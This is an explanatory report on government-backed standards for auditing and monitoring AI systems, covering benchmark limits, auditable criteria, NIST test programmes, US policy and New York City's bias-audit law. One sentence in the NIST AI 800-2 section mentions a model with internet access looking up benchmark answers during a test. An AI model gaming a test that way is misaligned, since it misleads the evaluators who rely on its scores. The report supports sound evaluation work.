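# Government-backed standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems

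## Benchmarks, standards, audits and monitoring

Government-backed standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems are published requirements that an auditor can check a system in use against, and that a government supports with money, staff, purchasing rules or law. Governments first measured AI with benchmarks, which describe a model on the day of a test. Public bodies in the United States, New York City, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Singapore now also want to know whether AI in real use meets written criteria and continues to meet them. How much they can find out depends heavily on how the criteria are worded, because many requirements that sound sensible let two honest auditors reach opposite findings.

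### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 medical questions with an answer key, that testers use to compare AI models under the same conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that automated benchmarks are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A common worry is construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people say it measures. NIST gives the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on maths problems while its users make claims about mathematical reasoning.

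A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The US federal definition, in the White House Office of Management and Budget's policy *Circular A-119* (2016), covers test methods, terminology and management practices but excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles would probably not count.

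An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, adds that someone must define the requirements before the audit begins, which matters a good deal for AI. Conformity assessment is a broader term for any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard or legal requirement. The assessment can be carried out by the supplier (first party), by a buyer or someone else with a user's interest (second party), or by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest (third party). An assessment by a consultant whom the supplier hires and controls is still first-party.

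Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a system, process or organisation meets a standard's requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent to do its work. Both are meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim about a system. ISO/IEC note that a certificate does not itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee.

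Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system after its users have started to rely on it. The standard supplies the criteria, an audit checks them at one time, and monitoring shows whether the finding still holds. It may well stop holding because of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. Certifiers in older industries handle this through what ISO/IEC call surveillance. They repeat the assessment to keep a certificate valid, and suspend or withdraw the certificate when the certified object no longer meets the requirements. An operator's own dashboard has no such effect unless somebody has written down which readings should trigger a new assessment.

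People use these terms more loosely in AI than in those industries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It uses "evaluation" for what many others call a benchmark. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on what "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" should mean in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

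### Models, systems and organisations

If a benefits agency uses AI to send incoming applications to the right teams, an auditor could examine the model, the deployed system or the organisation. The model is the trained component that reads a page and names a team. The deployed system is the model in real use, together with the scanners, software, data, staff and procedures around it. An audit of the organisation would cover who may change the model, who looks into complaints and whether anyone keeps records.

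A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. The model can pass its test while a misconfigured scanner crops every second page, and the agency can have excellent written procedures and still misdirect thousands of letters.

Auditors do confuse the model with the full system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on audits that look beyond the model. It cites an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Even among the 58 publications, one team set out to audit systems that classify skin cancers and then measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cancers it detects). Aerospace certifiers require evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a fault that could arise in the whole system calls for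 a test of the whole system. This rule seems to carry over to AI fairly easily.

The choice of what to audit also determines what access the auditor needs. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) says an auditor must at least be able to send a model inputs and observe its outputs, and that some questions also require access to its internals, its training data or company documents. If the agency rents its model from a developer, the auditor may need cooperation from both the agency and the developer.

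### How a 95% score becomes 8,000 errors

Suppose the agency's model scores 95% on a benchmark of only typed application forms. In use, it handles 100,000 applications a month, 20% of them handwritten, and it gets 80% of the handwritten ones right.

| Kind of application | Cases a month | Accuracy | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, as in the benchmark | 80,000 | 95% | 4,000 |
| Handwritten, absent from the benchmark | 20,000 | 80% | 4,000 |
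| All | 100,000 | 92% | 8,000 |

The benchmark implied 5,000 errors a month, but the agency gets 8,000. Half of them affect the fifth of applicants who write by hand. They are four times as likely as other applicants to get a wrong result, which the overall figure of 92% does not show.

Accuracy can also drift as the share of handwritten forms changes. If that share is *s*, overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.15*s*, or 92% when one fifth of forms are handwritten and 90% when one third are. The agency could lose those two points because a local library closed its computer room, with no change to the model, and a rerun of the benchmark would still return 95%. NIST researchers have used 22 language models to show how to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark results more soundly, but no calculation on typed forms will reveal that accuracy on handwritten forms is 80%. The example is generous, since it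 assumes that typed forms in real use are as easy as those in the test.

### Rewriting "the system shall be accurate"

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) observes that such texts set expectations without giving auditors an operational specification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly finds no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It recommends keeping records complete enough for a second auditor to verify the results.

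A criterion is auditable if it is worded so that competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same finding. The agency therefore has to specify the object being audited, a measurable property, a method, a threshold or decision rule, the required evidence and an expiry.

The first step is to define the object, because "the system" could mean several things. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) offers a checklist for doing this, which includes the intended purpose, conditions of use, target population and explicit exclusions. The requirement then becomes "Version 3 of the sorting system, including its scanners, shall be accurate on new benefit applications. Appeals are out of scope."

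"Accurate" might still mean the share of all applications that reach the right team, or the share of urgent ones that the system recognises as urgent. A well-known American dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, involved a similar choice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found the tool unfair because Black defendants who did not reoffend more often received high-risk scores. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data, but nobody had decided beforehand which property counted as fairness, and further auditing could not have settled that. The agency therefore has to choose a definition: the system shall send each application to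 the team named in the written routing rules, before any clerk corrects the routing.

The method specifies how to find the true answer. Here, two trained clerks route a random sample of real applications by hand, without being able to see the system's choice. The sample has to include enough handwritten applications, and deciding how many is a statistical problem that eventually arises in every monitoring scheme.

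Someone with authority must then set the threshold by deciding how many misdirected applications the public should tolerate, because measurement can't determine this. If the agency requires 90% accuracy overall and 85% on handwritten forms, the system in the example meets the first requirement but fails the second. It would have passed if the agency had set only the overall requirement. The decision rule must also account for chance variation in the sample, usually with a confidence interval, which is a range of values that are plausible given the sample.

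*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) is most useful on evidence. It describes an invented firm that uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, and claims that "a person approves every external email". The paper rewrites the claim to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The new claim cites version 3 of a policy, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. It also names separate records written by the agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway. One email was confirmed with a click in the chat window but has no approval on the server, and that single exception contradicts the claim. The verdict on another email is "undecidable" because a storage migration destroyed the relevant log. A verdict of "supported" would need proof that the records captured every email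 in scope and that each one complied with the policy.

The agency's criterion differs in that it sets a rate, so one misrouted letter does not prove a breach. But the lesson about records still applies. Before accepting an engagement, accountants who follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. An auditor has reason to hesitate if the sorting team alone writes and keeps the logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) likewise expects an auditor to establish what an agent did and under which circumstances, compare that with the rules, work out who is responsible and decide whether the records can be trusted.

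Last is the expiry. Owotogbe and colleagues point to changes in the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use as reasons why earlier results go stale, and each can become a trigger. With the handwritten share the earlier formula even suggests a number, because overall accuracy sinks to 90% when that share reaches one third. The full requirement might then read:

> Version 3 of the sorting system, including its scanners, shall send new benefit applications to the team specified in the agency's routing rules, without correction by a clerk. The auditor draws random samples of typed and handwritten applications from the past three months and weights them by each type's actual share of applications. Two clerks who cannot see the system's choice route each sampled application by hand, and a third settles disagreements. The system passes if the 95% confidence intervals for its accuracy are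 entirely above 90% for all applications and above 85% for handwritten ones. It fails if either interval is entirely below its threshold. Otherwise the auditor reports no verdict and enlarges the sample. The IT department, which does not run the sorter, supplies the scans, routing logs and version records. The finding expires after twelve months, after any change to the model, scanners or routing rules, or once handwritten applications exceed 30% of a month's total.

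This version is long and dull, but two auditors could use it. It covers much less than the original sentence and doesn't address whether anyone then pays the applicant correctly or on time. Zhao concedes that the email claim also became narrower, since its auditable form no longer covers emails without attachments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of a related problem in automated testing, where evaluators drift towards testing whatever a machine can score.

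Accuracy is also one of the easier properties to assess. Much AI safety research, as Vadlamani and colleagues complain, still relies on recognising unsafe behaviour on sight, which leaves auditors without a measurable property to start from. The formal vocabulary doesn't require precision either. ISO/IEC allow specified requirements to be "detailed or general", and let inspectors apply professional judgement to the general ones. A certificate can therefore rest on criteria that another certifier would interpret differently.

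### How governments back a standard

A government can fund a standard, write it, use it in procurement, cite it in law or enforce it. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out how the US government does each of these.

Funding includes grants, contracts and memberships, and less visible help such as hosting meetings, running joint tests and lending staff. Federal employees may vote in standards committees and chair them, but their participation does not commit their agency to the result.

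US law requires federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to ones they write themselves. Consensus standards come from bodies with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and general agreement, which need not be unanimous. An agency may write its own standard where no suitable one exists or the existing ones are impractical, but it must report why if it passes over an existing consensus standard. NIST staff take a middle course by writing "zero drafts" on AI topics and submitting them to standards bodies, which can then change them.

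Governments can apply a standard to AI suppliers by writing it into procurement contracts. This binds only suppliers who want the government's business, but a contract can also give the government the right to see logs and test results, access that outside auditors of AI often lack.

Citing a standard in law can make compliance compulsory for everyone the law covers, but it creates two practical problems. Many standards are copyrighted, so people may have to pay to read rules that bind them. The cited edition also becomes outdated. OMB tells agencies to review such references every three to five years, but AI developers replace models within months.

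To enforce a standard, a public authority checks conformity, or relies on private bodies to check it, and attaches consequences to failure. The US Office of Management and Budget has no general preference between a supplier's own declaration and independent certification, but asks agencies to weigh the risk of non-compliance against the cost of proving compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that breach their obligations, including those on accuracy, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

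American policy also tends to favour performance standards, which state a required result and leave the method to the supplier, over prescriptive ones, which dictate the method. For example, "Route 90% of applications correctly" is a performance requirement, while "Have a clerk check every handwritten form" is prescriptive. The prescriptive requirement is far easier to audit, because the auditor only has to look for the clerk's initials. The performance requirement is closer to what applicants care about, but it needs an agreed way to measure the result.

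## United States: research plans and government-run benchmarks

US agencies have long experience agreeing on how to measure results but much less experience auditing AI against requirements, and their research plans reflect this. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published a National AI R&D Strategic Plan in 2016 to guide federal spending on AI research, and revised it in 2019 and 2023. In each edition, Strategy 6 covers measuring and evaluating AI through standards and benchmarks.

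### Strategy 6 in three editions

The council divides the strategy into lines of effort. There were four in 2016 and 2019, and five in 2023.

| Line of effort | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a broad spectrum of AI standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Establishing AI technology benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing the availability of AI testbeds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engaging the AI community in standards and benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
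| Developing standards for auditing and monitoring of AI systems | No | No | Yes |

Auditing and monitoring were first listed as a separate item in May 2023, in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The 2016 list of needed standards already included traceability, meaning a record of events, which auditors need as evidence.

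The council did not explain the addition. Public comment may have contributed. The Executive Office of the President asked for views in February 2022, and most of the roughly 60 responses raised the safety of AI systems or their ethical, legal and social effects. NIST was also well placed to influence the text because it supplied ten of the 27 people on the writing team.

In the new line, the council writes that AI systems will need proper audits and regular monitoring, both for technical risks such as poor accuracy and for "sociotechnical" ones such as bias and loss of privacy. It concedes that many research questions about how to do this are unresolved, and that auditing is hard to scale. It calls for scalable techniques, new qualitative tools, enough trained people, feedback from humans in the loop, and institutions that can "undertake, oversee, and respond to audits".

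The benefits agency from the previous section shows why scale is a problem. Suppose its auditor needs 600 typed and 600 handwritten applications, and each of two clerks spends three minutes on each one. Auditing this one fairly simple system would take 120 hours of clerical work, not counting any review of its logs, and the finding would be valid for twelve months at most. A government with a thousand such systems would need more than 60 full-time staff just to route old letters.

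Qualitative tools matter because interviews and complaint files might show why clerks stopped correcting the system, or whether applicants knew they could appeal, which a count of misrouted letters can't. But two auditors can easily interpret the same interview differently, so these tools need agreed rules of interpretation before they can support an auditable criterion. The capacity to respond has the least to do with research, because measuring the sorter's errors well is of little use if no official has the authority to switch it off.

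None of the three sentences mentions a standard, despite the heading, and none assigns the work to an agency or sets a date. This is partly because the document is a research plan, and the council left regulation and governance to other federal documents. Elsewhere in Strategy 6, the council does write that claims of trustworthiness and compliance must be "verifiable and certifiable". Progress since then looks slow. Writing for NIST in March 2026, Kahra, Steed and colleagues still described best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as nascent.

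### Shared tests on data that NIST controls

The council had much more existing work to build on for benchmarks. It praised two NIST programmes, the Text Retrieval Conference and the Face Recognition Vendor Test, for giving developers data they could not otherwise get, encouraging them to compete, and producing figures that buyers could compare.

In the Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, NIST gives every team the same documents and search requests. The teams run their own search systems and send back ranked results, and human assessors judge which of the retrieved documents are relevant. In the face recognition test, developers instead send their finished software to NIST, whose staff run it on NIST's computers with photographs the developers have never seen. Developers therefore can't tune their software to the test images or choose which results to report.

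Face recognition software compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so neither rate is very useful without the other. NIST tests this one-to-one comparison, which a phone or passport gate might use, separately from one-to-many searches, which the police might use to look for one face among millions.

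In December 2019 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. They had run 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government files of police mugshots, visa photographs, immigration benefit applications and border crossing photographs.

For many algorithms, false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. In American mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for African American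 and Asian people. False matches were more common for women than for men, and more common for children and the oldest people than for middle-aged adults. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no measurable difference in false matches between demographic groups.

An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody. If false match rates differ by a factor of 100, a threshold that gives one false match per 100,000 comparisons of different people in one group gives 100 in the other. The operator may never notice if the second group is small. NIST's researchers did not investigate what causes the differences, although the results for Chinese algorithms suggest that training data matters. They advised system owners to find out how their own algorithm behaves, because algorithms differed so much.

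The face recognition test supplies several parts of an auditable criterion: a measurable property, a method and evidence that no supplier controls. But it has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't decide how many false matches are acceptable at a border or in a police station. The test also covers only the algorithm, not the cameras, database or staff.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how much NIST's tests leave out. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face search matched his driving licence photograph to a grainy still from a shop's security camera. The search product used algorithms from two companies that had taken part in the 2019 tests. The test results did indicate a risk of false matches for Black people, but they could not have shown that officers would submit a poor image and then treat the resulting lead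 as close to proof. An audit of the deployed system might have found this.

In 2023, NIST split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers identifying people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers other tasks, such as estimating someone's age or detecting a manipulated photograph. Both have continued to accept new algorithms, and NIST publishes regularly updated tables of their accuracy, including differences between demographic groups. These tables are better than most AI benchmarks in one respect, because NIST tests new versions of an algorithm separately and buyers can compare them with the old ones.

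### The 2026 evaluation platform

On 27 July 2026 NIST announced a similar arrangement for AI in general, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). AITE mainly addresses contamination. If test questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model's score then partly measures memory. NIST keeps the AITE test data in a closed environment and acts as a neutral host (NIST, 2026).

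Outsiders can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers contribute an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, they learn how well leading models perform on that data. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data and metrics. NIST intends to publish a leaderboard that includes a measure of uncertainty with each score. It hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data.

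That would help the benefits agency, which could contribute a set of handwritten applications and find out which models read them badly before it bought one, though it would still have to test its own scanners. AITE is small for now. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks all involve analyzing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period began in August 2026. NIST had results from only one model at launch, and its road map has four phases of growth but no dates.

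Participation is voluntary, as it is in the face recognition tests. Testing may also be technically harder than it was for face recognition, because many of the strongest AI models run only on their developers' computers and testers have to send the questions there. In 2023, the National Science and Technology Council had already identified a need for better ways to test AI that runs in the cloud.

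### Why a benchmark score is weak audit evidence

Even a secret and well-run test can measure the wrong thing. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines this problem in a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the papers behind them and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its makers chose the tasks and how they analysed the scores.

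About 78% of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions to be contested. Around 27% of the benchmarks, or roughly 120, used convenience samples, meaning tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain. Only about 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and only 16% of the benchmarks, about 70, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

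Bean and colleagues illustrate the sampling problem with no-calculator mathematics exams, where examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on such questions and still make mistakes with the awkward numbers in a real tax return. The review covers published research, so the private tests that companies run before a release may be better or worse.

Most benchmark reports also give an average from a single run, which conceals how reliable a system is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains the difference between average performance and reliability. Suppose two AI agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30, so its operator can give those to a person. The second has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If both attempt every task five times, the first will complete 70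 tasks all five times, while the second will do so for only about 17. The second agent would therefore not be much use to a benefits agency, despite having the same benchmark score.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults. The agents often handled the faults but made mistakes when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. The models are also now at least a year old.

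The same arithmetic applies to much more accurate models. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. It will score about 97% on a single run, but it will get only about 86% of the questions right on all five runs. Its failure rate by that stricter measure is 14% instead of 3%.

This makes a headline score hard to use in an audit, because a public agency is responsible for the letters it misreads even if it usually reads them correctly. The 86% is probably closer than the 97% to the requirement that matters to applicants.

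Some benchmark errors are mistakes in the answer key. On τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests, the Princeton University team found that an agent could solve a task correctly, be confident in its answer, and lose marks for overconfidence because the key was wrong. Self-knowledge scores improved for almost every agent when the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors. An auditor who relies on a benchmark inherits these mistakes, usually without being able to detect them.

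Finally, a benchmark may not reflect real use. NIST warns that some evaluators generalise their results beyond the test setting without justification, and it lists as an open question how well evaluations before deployment predict a system's functioning, risks and effects afterwards. The council's 2023 plan gives an example from industrial maintenance, where a benchmark may measure how often an AI system correctly predicts that a machine needs attention, but the operator cares about repair times and how often the machines are available.

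### The case for benchmarks, and NIST's guidance

Benchmarks are still useful. They are cheap, they test all models the same way, and another tester can repeat them. No audit of a single police force could have compared 189 face recognition algorithms. A buyer choosing among 20 models can run the same test on all of them in an afternoon, but can't audit 20 deployed systems, most of which don't exist yet. Rerunning a benchmark after a developer updates a model may also quickly reveal that something has broken.

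A bad score is also better evidence than a good one. A model that misroutes a third of clean, typed forms in a laboratory will almost certainly do badly with real post, so the agency can stop testing it. A good score shows only that the model has passed the easiest stage. Some of the weaknesses are also fairly cheap to fix. The Princeton measurements of consistency are automated, and five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, which is still much less than a field study.

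In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, on how to run such tests on language models and agents. It is meant for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI. The draft covers, in order, choosing an objective and benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main recommendations.

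An evaluator should first write down which capability the test is meant to measure and how the result will be used, then document whether the benchmark measures that capability directly or is only a proxy for it. During the test, the evaluator has to guard against cheating, such as a model with internet access looking up the answers. The report should include confidence intervals or standard errors and make no claims beyond the scope of the test. NIST says automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that remain stable over time, and less well when the judgement is subjective, the situation keeps changing or people take part in the task. Much of what governments want to audit falls into the second group.

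NIST has also tried to improve the statistics used to analyse benchmark results. A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions that could be asked. A simple average describes performance on that sample, while a buyer usually wants to know about the larger set. NIST AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate an AI model's ability and the difficulty of each question together, and tests them on three well-known benchmarks. The method can often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and NIST notes that it also shows how much of the variation comes from the questions. An auditor could use that to decide how many questions are enough.

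Two later drafts move away from fixed tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 as a four-stage method for organisations to design evaluations for their own purposes, instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the other draft, which is about uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal documents of late 2026 use for AI.) A study of uplift has to observe people working with the model, so it should come closer to testing the deployed system than a question set can. It also costs more, and results from different groups of people are harder to compare.

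All of this guidance is voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. NIST had not listed a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed, and the comment period for the uplift draft runs until 22 February 2027. An agency could still write the draft practices into a contract as the required method, but it would have to add its own threshold.

### The AI Action Plan and Senate bill S. 3952

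The Trump administration set out its own approach in July 2025. In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the section on evaluation describes it as a way to measure reliability and performance in regulated industries, and suggests that regulators explore its use when they apply existing law to AI. The administration asked for:

- guidelines with which federal agencies can evaluate AI for their own missions and for compliance with existing law
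- more research on how to measure and evaluate models
- meetings at least twice a year at which agencies and researchers share what they have learned
- testbeds where researchers can try AI systems in secure, realistic settings
- a NIST consortium to develop new measurement methods

The section does not mention auditing or the monitoring of systems after release. The closest topic it covers is compliance with existing law, because an agency that checks whether an AI system follows a statute is doing something like an audit.

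Much of the work fell to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former US AI Safety Institute, which NIST now calls CAISSI. The drafts on benchmarks and custom evaluations at least partly meet the request for guidelines. NIST has set up a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, and the National Science Foundation has funded testbeds in areas such as agriculture and transport. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

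The centre has also tested models itself. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary study, conducted with the UK's AI Security Institute, of Kimi K3's capabilities in cyberattacks and defence. The think tank considers this an established evaluation function but found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. The results could inform purchases through an agreement between the centre and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency. NIST says the agreement supports evaluation during procurement for USAi, a government platform for AI tools.

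The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the whole Action Plan. As of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and nobody outside government could verify the other 33. Agencies had done best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document. Evaluation guidance is that kind of task, so NIST's activity is weak evidence that agencies now test their AI systems differently.

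The White House also promised a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan with more emphasis on interpretability (understanding how models produce their outputs), control and robustness. The Wilson Center's account of the first year gives no sign of it, and the 2023 edition appears to be the latest. Its three sentences on auditing are therefore the most recent statement on the subject in a national AI research plan, though they come from an administration whose AI policy the present one has largely reversed.

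The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would establish the testing centre by statute, so that a future commerce secretary could not abolish it by reorganising NIST. Senator Todd Young introduced the bill on 26 February 2026 with one other Republican and two Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It does not appear to have become law.

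Under the bill, the centre would catalogue existing metrics and evaluation methods, test whether they work, and produce resources for agencies that want to run their own evaluations. Testing the existing methods would address the problem that Bean and colleagues documented. But the centre's mission would be to help develop voluntary best practices, and it would assess AI systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer, so a developer could still refuse to show an evaluator its logs. The only heading in the bill's table of contents that mentions audits is about temporary fellows, outside experts who would work for the government.

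## New York City: a bias audit built on one ratio

Federal testing of AI in the United States is voluntary, but New York City has made one kind of audit compulsory. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote have had to commission a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It prescribes one main calculation for them. Researchers and state auditors have since examined the results, including whether employers comply.

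### Which tools and which auditors

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under the rule, the law covers software that predicts or classifies, for example by scoring a candidate's technical skills or recommending an interview. A computer must have determined at least some of the inputs or their weights, so the law doesn't cover a checklist that a manager weights by hand. It also doesn't cover software that only transcribes interviews or converts CVs.

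The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks use the same product to rank CVs. The first needs an audit because it interviews the 50 highest-ranked candidates, while the second does not because it tells recruiters to treat the rank as one of three equal factors.

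This test was controversial from the start. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 comments the department received in its last round of consultation. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep it, and the department did.

An independent auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must never have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer still chooses the auditor, who needs no licence or accreditation.

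An employer may not use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. Before the employer uses the tool, the jobs section of its website must show the audit's date, a summary of the results and the date the employer first used the tool. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rate and ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must stay online for six months after the tool's last use. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting another selection process if one is available, but it does not have to offer one.

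Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement. Employers don't have to send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public register of them.

### How auditors calculate the ratio

The rules define two rates, because some tools select candidates and others only score them:

- **Selection rate:** the number of people in a group who move forward, divided by the number in that group who applied.
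- **Scoring rate:** the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants in the sample.
- **Impact ratio:** a group's selection or scoring rate, divided by the highest such rate of any group.

Auditors calculate these separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. With the department's seven racial and ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios. Here is a smaller example with three groups.

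| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 400 | 96 | 24% | 0.80 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.67 |

Group C has the lowest ratio, but it has only 20 members, and selecting one more of them would have raised its rate to 25% and its ratio to 0.83, which is better than B's. In a group that small, a gap as large as the one between A and C would arise by chance quite often. The gap between A and B is smaller but is stronger evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in 40. Ranking the groups by ratio alone therefore puts them in the wrong order of concern. The rules don't require a confidence interval, although anyone with the published counts can calculate one.

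C makes up 1.4% of the 1,420 applicants, and the rules let an auditor omit the impact ratio of any group below 2%. The summary must still explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and its rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio by dividing 20% by 30%. The department adopted this exception out of concern that small groups give unreliable results, but the exception depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In one of the department's own examples, with 168 applicants, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men get a ratio because they are 2.4% of the total. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900.

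The scoring rate can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

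### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's calculations, for a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination law.

The arithmetic comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which do set a threshold. Under the four-fifths guideline, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The employer may then have to justify the procedure. Group B, at 0.80, would just meet the threshold and C would not, although the guidelines also make allowances for small numbers. The guideline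 is a rule of thumb, so an employer can discriminate unlawfully with a ratio above 0.80 or have a good defence with one below it. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give this kind of enforcement low priority, so the guideline probably matters less than it did when the city wrote its rules.

New York requires employers to publish a ratio that federal agencies or private litigants could use against them, and offers them no protection in return. Publishing a bad ratio may be riskier than publishing nothing, because a discrimination case can cost more than the theoretical maximum fine for one continuing violation, which is $547,500 a year.

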